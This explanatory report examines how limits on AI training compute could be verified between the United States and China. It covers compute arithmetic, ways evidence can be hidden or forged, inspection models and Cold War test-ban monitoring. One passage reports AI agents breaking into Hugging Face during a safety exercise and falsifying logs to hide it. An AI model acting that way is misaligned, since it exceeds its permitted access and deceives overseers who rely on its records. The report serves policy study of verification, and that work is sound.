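# Verifying limits on AI training when evidence may be hidden, forged or discredited

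## What a limit on AI training is and what checking it requires

A limit on AI training caps how much computing a developer may use to build a new AI model. Researchers have proposed such limits as agreements between states, especially the United States and China, where most of the leading developers work. They worry that companies and governments are racing towards systems that nobody knows how to control. A state that stopped while its rival carried on would give up its lead and gain little safety, so each would want to know whether the other had stopped.

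Verification means gathering evidence about whether a party is keeping an agreement and using it to judge compliance. Monitoring covers only the gathering of evidence. The judging ends in a compliance finding, an official decision that a party has or has not broken the agreement. A government that wanted to cheat could interfere with either step. It could hide chips from the monitors, or it could leave the evidence alone and try to persuade those judging compliance not to believe it.

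### How training works and why proposals count compute

The models behind chatbots and coding agents consist of billions of numbers, called weights, which start out random. Training gives them useful values. A program feeds the model text cut into short pieces called tokens, has it predict each next token, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens.

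Almost all of the work in training is multiplying and adding decimal numbers. One such operation is a FLOP, and the size of a training run is the number of FLOP it takes. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per weight per token, so a model with 100 billion weights that trains on 2 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Compute is a broader term for the processing AI chips do or their capacity to do it.

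No single chip gets through that much arithmetic in a useful time. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak. In a real run it sits idle for much of the time while data arrive from memory or from other chips, and 40% of the peak is a reasonable figure for what a developer gets out of it. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds. In that time a cluster of 100,000 H100s performs

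100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

One H100 would need some 25,000 years for the same job.

An H100 draws about 700 watts, or roughly 1.3 kilowatts with its share of the server, the network and the cooling. The whole cluster therefore needs about 130 megawatts, roughly what 100,000 American homes use on average. Computation and power both scale in proportion to the number of chips, so 10,000 chips give 3 × 10^25 FLOP on 13 megawatts, and 1,000 chips give 3 × 10^24 FLOP on 1.3 megawatts. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so a cluster built from them would reach the same FLOP totals on less electricity.

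Those numbers are the main reason proposals count compute. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for verification on that fact. Clusters also have a fixed address and a power connection, which makes them easier to find. A limit on what a model can do would address the danger more directly, but nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. If the limit comes after a dangerous model already exists, governments have to control its use as well as further training, which is far more intrusive.

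Compute is still only a stand-in for danger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mainly at the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between the two. Inspectors might establish beyond doubt that training a model took fewer than a given number of operations, but they would not have shown that this number was the right limit.

### The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues

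The draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is specific enough to test verification methods against. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and think the only acceptable course is to prevent superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until someone knows how to make it safe. That could take decades. The draft is therefore strict, but it is also useful to readers who disagree with that view, because a looser limit would require the same kinds of evidence with more room for error.

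The draft sets two thresholds for the amount of compute used in training. It bans training above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaves training below 10^22 unrestricted. The ban would have covered well-known models of 2025. By the paper's estimates, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using existing models, because the draft applies to new training.

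Member states would enforce the thresholds by finding existing AI chips, moving them into monitored facilities, and tracking new ones as they leave the factory. Outside those facilities, the draft bans any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents (the processing power of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025). Scher and colleagues argue that existing chips would need to be found even though new production will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They also don't think voluntary registration would be enough, since the United States and China would each assume the other was holding chips back.

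Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the facilities. Their basic task would be to tell whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one (inference). Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later take over part of this work. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the verification. An Executive Council would oversee that body and judge compliance. Its first members would be the United States and China, the two states with the most reason to suspect each other, and both would keep collecting their own intelligence.

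The arithmetic from the worked example shows what a monitor must do to check these limits. The table uses the same assumptions (H100s at 40% of peak, 1.3 kilowatts per chip).

| H100s | FLOP in 90 days | Power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 130 MW | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 13 MW | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 1.3 MW | 29 days |
| 320 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 0.4 MW | 90 days |
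| 16 | 5.0 × 10^22 | 0.02 MW | 5 years |

Frontier development takes thousands of chips, as the case for verification assumes, but the draft's ban starts much lower. A violator could reach the banned level in three months with about 320 H100s, which would draw less than half a megawatt and cost around $10 million at the price above, or in a year with 80. The limit of 16 chips looks less arbitrary beside these numbers, because 16 chips would need five years to break the ban. They would, however, pass the 10^22 mark, where approval becomes compulsory, in 18 days.

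At first, probably no one would cheat to carry out a training run of 10^24 FLOP, because models from larger runs are already in circulation and a covert run of that size would add little to them. A violation that changed the balance between two powers would more likely need 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, which would take thousands or tens of thousands of chips.

A limit on chips offers less protection as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer three years from now could match a present-day run of 10^24 FLOP with about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, which twelve H100s, fewer than the limit of 16, could deliver in 90 days. The compute required can also fall suddenly. The transformer, the design underlying today's language models, is thought to have cut it about sevenfold on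 its own.

For this reason the draft also restricts research into better training methods. This restriction is the hardest part of the draft to check, because a new algorithm has no power connection to detect. The proposed evidence would come from interviews, whistleblowers, and intelligence on the people with the right skills, who number in the thousands or tens of thousands by the paper's estimate.

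Verification also does not stop a party that leaves the agreement openly. The draft does not require existing chips to be destroyed, so such a party could restart training quickly. Verification would alert the other parties, but their response, from sanctions up to disrupting the project, would be a matter of enforcement.

### Declared and undeclared uses

A verifier starts from a declaration, a party's own statement of its chips, sites or training runs. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking whether the declared uses of compute are what the party says they are and checking whether there are undeclared uses.

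Suppose a country declares a data centre with 100,000 H100s and says the chips run existing models for customers. To check the declared work, inspectors would want to confirm that the models and their outputs were produced as the operator claims. They might also have to confirm that the models have any properties the agreement requires, such as a particular result on a safety test.

The search for undeclared training starts in the same building as the declared work, by checking whether that work accounts for everything the chips did. In the example, a third of one percent of the site's capacity over 90 days is enough for a banned run of 10^24 FLOP. An accounting method with an error of 1% would be impressive engineering, but it would still leave room for three such runs.

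Inspectors must also consider undeclared facilities elsewhere in the country or abroad. An undeclared facility is a data centre or stock of chips that a party should have declared but did not. Baker and colleagues include large collections of chips scattered over many places, which would not look like a data centre. Even complete access to every declared site gives inspectors no direct evidence about undeclared ones. It can help indirectly, because a careful comparison of the chips made and sold with those installed at declared sites may show that some are missing.

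The working paper is fairly hopeful that states could eventually check compliance through six largely independent layers of evidence, ranging from security features in the chips to whistleblowers, though the technical layers will probably remain open to circumvention until research is much further along. Because much of the technology does not exist yet, this conclusion rests on existing literature, 18 interviews with experts and the team's own analysis. It applies only to "large-scale" use of compute, meaning thousands of chips for several months. The 320-chip run in the table falls below that scale, so the conclusion does not cover everything that the Scher draft would ban.

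### Five ways to corrupt the evidence

Checking a limit on AI training differs from ordinary measurement because the party being checked may be working against the examiner, and outsiders may have their own reasons to want the agreement to fail. Either can interfere with the monitor who collects evidence, the body that decides whether the party has complied, or the public, whose support the monitor and that body depend on.

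Denial prevents a monitor from seeing true evidence. For example, a host may keep inspectors out of a hall or conceal a building's purpose from satellites. The monitor still receives true evidence, but too little of it. If the monitor notices the denial, it can count against the host. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can define refusal to cooperate as a breach in its own right, and that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors may presume that refusal indicates a real violation.

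Deception also targets the monitor, by supplying false evidence. An operator might stage a permitted workload for inspectors to measure while running the real one elsewhere. Successful deception can leave the monitor confident in a wrong conclusion, whereas successful denial usually leaves the monitor uncertain.

Falsified records are declarations, invoices, shipping papers or computer logs that someone has altered or invented. They are a kind of deception, but they have their own name because the monitor collects them and the judging body may still be reading them months later, when nobody can go back and look at the machine. AI systems can also falsify records. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* relays a Reuters account that in 2026 nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to cover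 their tracks by falsifying logs. An inspector who relies on a data centre's own logs therefore has to consider that an AI system may have falsified them, even if the operator is honest.

Disinformation is false information that someone spreads on purpose, in this context to shape what the public, officials or inspectors believe about compliance. It usually targets the public and influences the judging body through public pressure. A cheat can use it to look innocent. Someone can also use it to blame a violation on a party that has complied, or to persuade voters that the inspectors are spies.

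Covert influence is a state's hidden effort to sway another country's debate or decisions. It targets the public and the judging body, meaning the officials, legislators and experts who decide what the evidence shows. Everything said in such a campaign may be true, but the audience does not know who is behind it. Under the Scher draft, the members of the judging body are governments, so a campaign that shifted one member country's politics could affect a compliance finding without altering any measurements.

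### Where diplomacy stands

As of late November 2026, no binding international limit on AI training exists. The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks but have published nothing that would cap anyone's compute.

The talks became formal in September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that a first exchange had just taken place. On 25 and 26 September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. According to the wording quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American statement called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese statement called it an "AI Dialogue".

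The next exchange was due in November, around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The Chinese summary promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would contain or when they would be negotiated. Press accounts of the summit mention no separate session of the dialogue and no working incident channel.

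The most definite result concerns the military use of AI. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that AI should never take major military action on its own, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The understanding would not restrict training even if both sides fully complied.

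Binding limits seem unlikely soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, told reporters before the summit that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Despite the talk of guardrails, Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". In the week of the summit, his administration tightened its controls on AI chips, including Chinese companies' remote access to them. Remote access also matters to verification, because a developer who rents chips abroad can train a model without owning a data centre at home.

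Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement is missing, and propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. The incident channel is the closest thing to such a first stage, but much of it has yet to be built. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and they would probably need technical staff to do this. A training limit would require much the same arrangements, with a number of FLOP as the threshold for notification.

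## How false information changes what evidence can prove

Monitors would rarely observe a banned training run directly. They would see signs of one, such as an unexplained load on the power grid or a tip from an employee, and would have to judge how likely a violation was to have caused them. They could use Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, to calculate how much a sign should change that judgement and how much damage a false sign can do.

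### What an alarm proves

Take an invented example. A monitor puts the chance that a country has a secret training project at 5%. Statisticians call this starting estimate the prior. The monitor's warning system raises an alarm in 80% of cases where a project exists and in 5% of cases where there is none. After an alarm, the probability of a project is

P(project | alarm) = P(alarm | project) × P(project) ÷ P(alarm)
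= (0.80 × 0.05) ÷ (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 46%.

Suppose 100 out of 2,000 countries have a project, and 80 of those set off the alarm. The other 1,900 are honest, but 95 of them set it off too. That makes 175 alarms, of which 80 are true. The system is seldom wrong about any one country, but most of its alarms are false because cheats are rare.

If someone plants forged invoices and doctored images that cause 20% of honest countries to set off the alarm, there will be 380 false alarms and the same 80 true ones, so an alarm will mean only a 17% chance of a project. Although the planted evidence hides no projects, it makes true alarms harder to believe, which helps a cheat who expects to set one off.

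The 17% applies only if the monitor knows about the planting. A monitor who doesn't know will keep treating each alarm as a 46% chance of a violation, and will accuse too many innocent countries. If a rumour instead convinces the monitor that forgeries are common when they are not, the monitor will treat a sound alarm as a 17% chance when the correct figure is 46%. A campaign to persuade people that the evidence is forged can therefore do much of the harm of forgery, even if nobody forges anything.

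Concealment makes the absence of an alarm weaker evidence that a country is honest. With the original system, 20 of the 100 cheats and 1,805 of the honest countries set off no alarm, so silence reduces the probability of a project from 5% to 1.1%. If cheats learn to hide well enough that the system detects just 30% of them, silence reduces the probability only to 3.7%.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) describes a similar case before the Iraq War. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction, though it had suspended its programmes by 1996. The agencies had almost no direct evidence, but they did not expect any because they knew Iraq was good at hiding things. This reasoning was not absurd, since a monitor who starts out 80% sure that a project exists, and expects to detect only one project in ten, will still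 be 79% sure after detecting nothing. But silence from such a weak monitoring system could not have corrected a mistaken initial belief.

The example also assumes that the monitor knows the error rates, which is a strong assumption when methods of hiding are changing. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models a contest between technologies that help a state hide a nuclear programme and technologies that help others find it. In the model, commercial AI steadily improves concealment, while detection improves in jumps after each crisis. The main result is that the range of plausible detection rates widens over time. The model is meant as an aid to thinking, not a forecast, and it concerns nuclear weapons, but monitors of AI training face the same difficulty. A monitor who knows only that the detection rate is between 30% and 80% cannot say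 how strongly a lack of detections supports the conclusion that no violation occurred.

### When two reports count as one

A second alarm from a separate source would make the evidence much stronger. If two systems have the original error rates and make their mistakes independently, both will raise an alarm for 64 of the 100 cheats but for fewer than five of the 1,900 honest countries. A country that sets off both alarms therefore has a 93% chance of having a project.

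If both systems received the same planted story, the second alarm sounds whenever the first does, so the probability stays at 46%. Partial overlap also makes the second alarm much less informative. If half of the honest countries that set off one system also set off the other, two alarms raise the probability only to about 57%.

Where reports come from matters more than how many there are. A newspaper, a think tank and a foreign intelligence service may all have relied on the same forged shipping record. One trick may fool two sensors of the same make. The six layers of evidence that Baker and colleagues propose for AI are useful to the extent that a cheat would need a different trick for each.

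### Why random inspection can deter

Bayes' rule treats the country's decision whether to cheat as already made. A real government would decide with the inspectors in mind, and inspection games model that decision mathematically. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) starts from the facts that the inspected party may manipulate the data and that inspectors never have enough money to check everything.

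Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country has ten declared data centres and inspectors can visit three each season. The government would gain 1 unit from an undetected training run and lose 3 if the inspectors found it. Cheating then benefits the government on average only if the chance of detection is below 25%. Inspectors who choose the three sites at random and always recognise a violation have a 30% chance of finding it, so the government does better by complying, even though seven sites go unvisited. If the government knew which sites would be visited, from a fixed rota or a leaked list of the draw, it would use another site and the inspections would not deter it.

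The margin in this example is small. If inspectors recognise only 80% of the violations they visit, the chance of detection falls to 24% and cheating becomes worthwhile again. If they recognise every violation but the government can get half of their findings dismissed, the chance of punishment is only 15%, the same as if the government had hidden half of the violations from them.

Avenhaus and his co-authors also show that an inspector can gain by publicly committing to a strategy. Without that commitment, an inspector who expected everyone to comply would be tempted to save money by not inspecting, and a government that foresaw this would cheat. The inspector announces the probability of a visit but keeps the choice of sites secret.

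The results of inspection models depend heavily on assumptions about what the two sides want. A common simplification is to treat inspection as a zero-sum game, in which whatever helps the inspector hurts the inspected party. *Inspector Leadership*, a textbook chapter on the subject, questions this on the grounds that both sides want to avoid false alarms and that inspected parties nearly always choose to obey the rules. According to *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992), an inspector can set the best test using only the rates of false alarms and missed violations, provided the timing of detection doesn't matter to anyone. That condition fails for AI training, because detecting a violation after the model has been trained and copied is too late to stop it.

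In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models an AI pause as a game in which timing matters. Two countries agree to stop making their models more capable, but each can secretly continue. In Gan's illustrative values, a country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats undetected, and 1.0 in an open race. If the rival discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and the cheater gets 1.0. Cheating is no better than complying once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5.

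"In time" means before the lagging country, if it cheats, catches up with the leader. Catching up takes 12 months if the cheating starts when the pause does. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a country that cheats later has more compute and needs less time, under six months by the end of the second year. Monitors therefore have to get faster. From around month 19, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than either country gains from the agreement.

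A detection rate of 32% makes cheating unattractive only to a government that values the outcomes as Gan does. A government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Even with the most monitoring the two countries would pay for in this example, a cheat would have a 51% chance of success at the start of the pause.

Gan also assumes that every finding is true and that the rival acts on it. Under Gan's payoffs, if the rival dismissed half of all true findings as fabrications, monitors would need to detect 64% of secret projects to deter them. If instead there were a 20% chance that planted evidence would restart the race while both countries complied, compliance would be worth less, and the necessary rate would rise to about 45%. At Gan's price for monitoring, either change would make the agreement unaffordable from its first day. The exact percentages mean little, because Gan concedes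 that no evidence guides the underlying values, but it is more certain that both problems raise the necessary detection rate. Coe and Vaynman, whose model contains no false alarms, note that more of them would make any deal harder to sustain, because a state could comply and still be punished.

Technical work on AI verification has mostly not addressed this problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of proposed mechanisms, lists active concealment as under-investigated. It also does not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement or what would happen after a violation.

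### How access reveals weaknesses

Gan's game counts the resources that monitoring uses up but leaves out the secrets it gives away. For Coe and Vaynman, the secrets are the main reason arms control is rare. They begin with a puzzle. Arms races are expensive, and a state can prove that it is keeping an agreement by letting the other side look, so rivals ought to make such agreements often. Their explanation has five premises:

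1. Limits would save both sides money and risk, so a deal leaves each of them better off.
2. A state would still cheat if it expected to get away with it. The deal therefore needs some minimum chance of detection, which is higher when cheating would bring a bigger advantage or bring it sooner.
3. Satellites and spies sometimes provide that chance by themselves. When they don't, the state has to open itself to inspection.
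4. Inspection also exposes things that have nothing to do with the agreement, such as weak defences or the location of targets, and these would help the other side in a war or an arms race.
5. Beyond a certain degree of openness, the monitoring state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. The inspected state foresees this and refuses to go that far.

A deal with inspections is possible only if the openness needed to detect cheating is less than the openness at which exploitation becomes tempting. Otherwise there is no deal, even if the state refusing inspection has nothing to hide. Without the fourth premise, the model always allows a deal, however tempting the violation, because the inspected state could open up completely without losing anything.

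A refusal to allow inspection is also weak evidence of a violation when the party refusing has another reason to keep inspectors out. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces and his security service, and senior American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons. On Coe and Vaynman's reading, he feared that inspectors would help the United States overthrow him, so he would have obstructed them whether or not he had weapons. An AI agreement that treated every refusal as a violation would have the same problem at data centres that also do military work.

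Their evidence from the years between the world wars fits the theory well. The naval treaties signed in Washington and London limited large warships without any inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies and newspapers were almost certain to notice it. Talks on land and air forces failed. Limits on those would have needed inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how far its military stocks had run down, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". But the authors chose these cases, and negotiations fail for many reasons at once, so the theory needed a test on a wider set of technologies.

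### Where AI compute fits

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask how two properties of a technology affect the chances of controlling it. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on how physically different the two versions are, how separately they are developed and deployed, and how fast one can be converted into the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Wider use means an inspector will come across more unrelated secrets.

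| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| Uses easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with a mix of verification methods | Warships and aircraft: agreements relying on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Uses hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections | Drones since 2006, cyber weapons: no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone", where detecting a violation requires inspection so close that it reveals too much. They examined 24 technologies over 29 periods and rated 23 of the periods as strong support for their theory, one as moderate support, five as neutral and none as evidence against it. That record is impressive, but they did the rating themselves, and only five of the periods fall in the dead zone. One of those five, motor vehicles since 1885, is recorded only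 as having no agreements, which is weak evidence that anyone tried hard to get one.

They also place AI in the dead zone, but they have military AI software in mind, and their data leave out components such as microprocessors. A limit on training compute raises a somewhat different question, because it would apply to civilian and military runs alike, so inspectors would not need to know what a model was for. Similarly, Coe and Vaynman say that in the interwar years a ban on making any mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones, would have been easier to check than a ban on military ones, but at a heavy cost to the economy.

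Inspectors would have to distinguish training from inference. The same chips in the same hall do both, and an operator can switch between them by loading different software. Compute is therefore among the worst items on the list for physical difference and speed of conversion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) accordingly separates the goal of locating AI chips from the goal of checking that chips at a known location are not carrying out a large training run. Compute is also very widely used. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector who examined its chips, network traffic and workloads could learn how fast the state can mobilise computing power and which sites support its armed forces.

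Compute therefore has no single place in the table. A large training site is distinctive from the outside, so a limit that concerned only such sites could rely heavily on intelligence. What the chips inside are doing belongs in the dead zone. The stricter the limit, the smaller the share of a site's capacity that could break it, and the more verification depends on knowing what the chips are doing.

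Governments can also separate a technology's military and civilian uses. In the early 1960s American satellites could already see Soviet launch sites, but analysts struggled to tell the space programme from the missile programme because both used the same boosters and facilities. By 1971 the missiles were in silos and the space rockets had their own large launch sites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this change, as well as better satellites, made the missile agreements of the 1970s possible. Governments could try something similar with compute by keeping large-scale civilian training in dedicated buildings, away from military and intelligence work. Inspecting those buildings would then be less dangerous for the host, but questions would remain about the military data centres, which could train a model just as well.

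### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

In an article published in August 2026, Daley, an AI specialist at Western University in Canada, argues that a technically stronger monitor can leave less room for agreement. He considers a deal in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance, and he assumes that both want the warning this would give.

In this argument, the host's secrecy and doubts about its compliance reinforce each other. AI tools that detect a banned training run in monitoring data can also extract secrets from the same data, such as the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments or the reliability of a country's chips. The host cannot know what future tools will find in data it has already handed over, so it assumes the worst and provides less. Less data leaves more doubt about compliance. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification,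 Daley writes that domestic opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard takes more access, which worries the host even more.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, better tools reduce both the access a monitor needs to detect cheating and the access a host can safely give. Suppose, on an invented scale of 0 to 100, that the monitor needs 40 and the host can safely allow 60. Tools that lower those figures to 30 and 35 shrink the room for a deal from 20 points to 5, while tools that lower them to 20 and 55 widen it to 35. Daley's loop requires the safe level to fall faster than the necessary one, which the logic does not guarantee.

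Some historical cases went the other way. The 1964 talks on freezing missile numbers failed, but the similar SALT I talks later succeeded, in part because satellites had improved. This is only weak evidence against Daley, since satellite spying requires no permission and would have happened with or without a treaty. The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned land-based intermediate-range missiles, is a better test because it depended on access. American negotiators proposed a sensor at a Soviet missile factory that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. According to Coe and Vaynman, this helped both sides to see inspections as tolerable after years of thinking them too dangerous. Another reason was that the Soviet leadership had decided its generals were using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence.

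*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) offers a theoretical reason for optimism. If verification stops a defector from building a large lead, defecting is worth less and the agreement becomes more stable. In the model, this reduces how much access the monitor needs. But the benefit depends on verification that works and that the host has accepted, and Daley doubts the host will accept it.

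Daley's loop is best treated as a real risk of badly designed monitoring, not as a general law. The INF sensor shows that a better instrument can make more deals possible when it establishes one narrow fact. Daley in effect accepts this, because his remedy is "filterability", meaning monitoring that passes on little beyond the compliance result and lets the host check what information left the building. He regards it as unproven against a determined state. A missile's type is also much simpler to establish than the history of a hundred thousand chips, and the full loop has not yet been observed in any AI negotiation.

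Experiments could settle part of the question. One team would try to detect banned runs from a system's output, while another would try to extract secrets from the same output combined with public information. Daley's case would be weaker if better AI tools kept improving detection but helped the second team little. It would also be weaker if, in negotiations, a government with a better tool asked for less access or a host offered more. It would be stronger if hosts stopped sharing data they had previously shared and cited the new tools as the reason.

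## Cold War monitoring from a distance

For most of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other's weapons programmes from outside with seismographs, satellites and radio receivers, which treaties later called "national technical means". Each side could use these tools without the other's permission but could not enter buildings to check the findings. Enough information has since come out to compare what the monitors believed with what was true.

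### Telling a test from an earthquake

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks on a ban on all nuclear tests. Monitors expected to detect tests in the air from their radioactive debris and tests at sea from the sound they send through the water. A deep underground test traps its debris, so distant monitors can detect only the shaking of the ground, which earthquakes also cause. About ten earthquakes a day produce waves as strong as those from Rainier, a small American underground test of 1957. Rainier's yield was 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT), compared with about 13 kilotons for the Hiroshima bomb.

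According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the experts who met in Geneva in 1958 accepted only one way of telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, and the ground at some stations first moves down. With small events, background noise hides this first movement. Western experts pointed out that it was also easy to fake, because swapping a few wires in a seismograph would reverse the recorded movement and make a blast look like an earthquake. They therefore refused to rely on stations that the suspected country would staff.

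The experts had data from just one contained underground test, Rainier. They recommended a network of 160 to 170 land stations and expected it to identify 90% of events as strong as a 5-kiloton test. New American tests that autumn made identification look much harder. In 1959 Carl Romney, a seismologist with the US Air Force, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton test. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the correct number was about zero.

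Richards and Zavales trace this to several mistakes that compounded. Romney's figure for earthquakes of magnitude 4 and above was more than twice too high. He also underrated what a global network could detect, and he converted magnitude into yield with a formula that did not fit Soviet rock. The formula, with m for magnitude and Y for the yield in kilotons, was

m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y,

so a magnitude of 4.75 meant about 19 kilotons. Later measurements at the main Soviet test site gave m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y, and there the same magnitude means only 2.5 kilotons. The Americans could hear much smaller Soviet tests than they realised.

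In March 1960 Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia and reported that the shock matched that of a 5-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, would not accept this because the Soviets had given no details to confirm it. It was reasonable to ask a rival for details, but the report was about right, and because Latter distrusted it, the Americans missed a correction they needed.

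Mistakes could also help a cheat. In December 1961 the United States set off a 3-kiloton nuclear explosion about 350 metres down in a salt deposit in New Mexico, and seismologists calculated from the signals that it was 130 kilometres deep. Under a real treaty, that error would have led monitors to mistake a nuclear test for an earthquake.

### Muffling a blast in a cavity

In 1959 Latter presented a way to hide nuclear tests called cavity decoupling. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes and permanently deforms the rock around it, which sends strong waves into the earth. If the bomb hangs in a large enough cavity, the pressure spreads over the walls and is too low to deform them permanently. The walls spring back, and the waves are much weaker. Latter calculated that the signal could shrink by a factor of up to 300, which would hide all but the largest tests.

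The Soviet delegates were outraged and asked why a country serious about an agreement would spend its time inventing ways to evade it. But a monitor has to know how someone might cheat, and the physics was sound, as Soviet scientists eventually conceded. British and American experiments with TNT supported it, though the American ones pointed to a factor below 300. It was still unclear whether anyone could do it secretly with a real bomb.

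Practical work made decoupling, the muffling of a nuclear test in an underground cavity, look less threatening. In 1962 American engineers planned a cavity for a test of just 0.1 kilotons and expected it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not begun to dig. The *Executive Summary* of a 1988 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, put the reduction in seismic signal at a factor of up to 70 for low-frequency waves but only 7 to 10 for high-frequency ones. The office judged that nobody could secretly build a cavity big and strong enough to muffle 10 kilotons. It considered decoupling a test of a few kilotons in salt feasible, and a cheat might pass off the remaining signal as a quarry blast.

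Decoupling was therefore a real loophole for small tests, but opponents of a ban argued as if the loophole were large. In March 1963 Romney was still telling Congress that decoupling could weaken signals by a factor of 200. The two sides applied different standards of proof, and neither standard followed from the measurements. Daley describes how opponents relied on the assumptions most favorable to a cheater and treated any remaining possibility of evasion as disqualifying, while supporters stressed how difficult evasion would be and the consequences of being caught.

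### Three inspections or seven

Visits by inspectors were supposed to settle the cases that seismographs left open. In 1960 the United States asked for about 20 a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. By February 1963, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the Americans had come down to seven, while the Soviets would still agree to only two or three. (The same numbers divided the two sides on a separate question. The United States wanted seven automatic seismic stations in the Soviet Union, and the Soviets would accept three.)

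American estimates by then suggested that 10 to 15 events of magnitude 4.75 or more would go unidentified in the Soviet Union each year. Suppose there were twelve, one of them was a secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test when they visited. Three inspections would have a 25% chance of catching it, and seven would have a 58% chance. If three of the twelve were tests, the chances of catching at least one would rise to 62% and 95%. Real inspectors would do better by starting with the most suspicious events. Seven inspections were clearly worth more than three, but even three would have posed a serious risk to a government that needed a series of tests.

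Neither government based its number on a calculation like this. Daley calls both figures political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections were necessary. The Soviets objected that inspectors would be spies.

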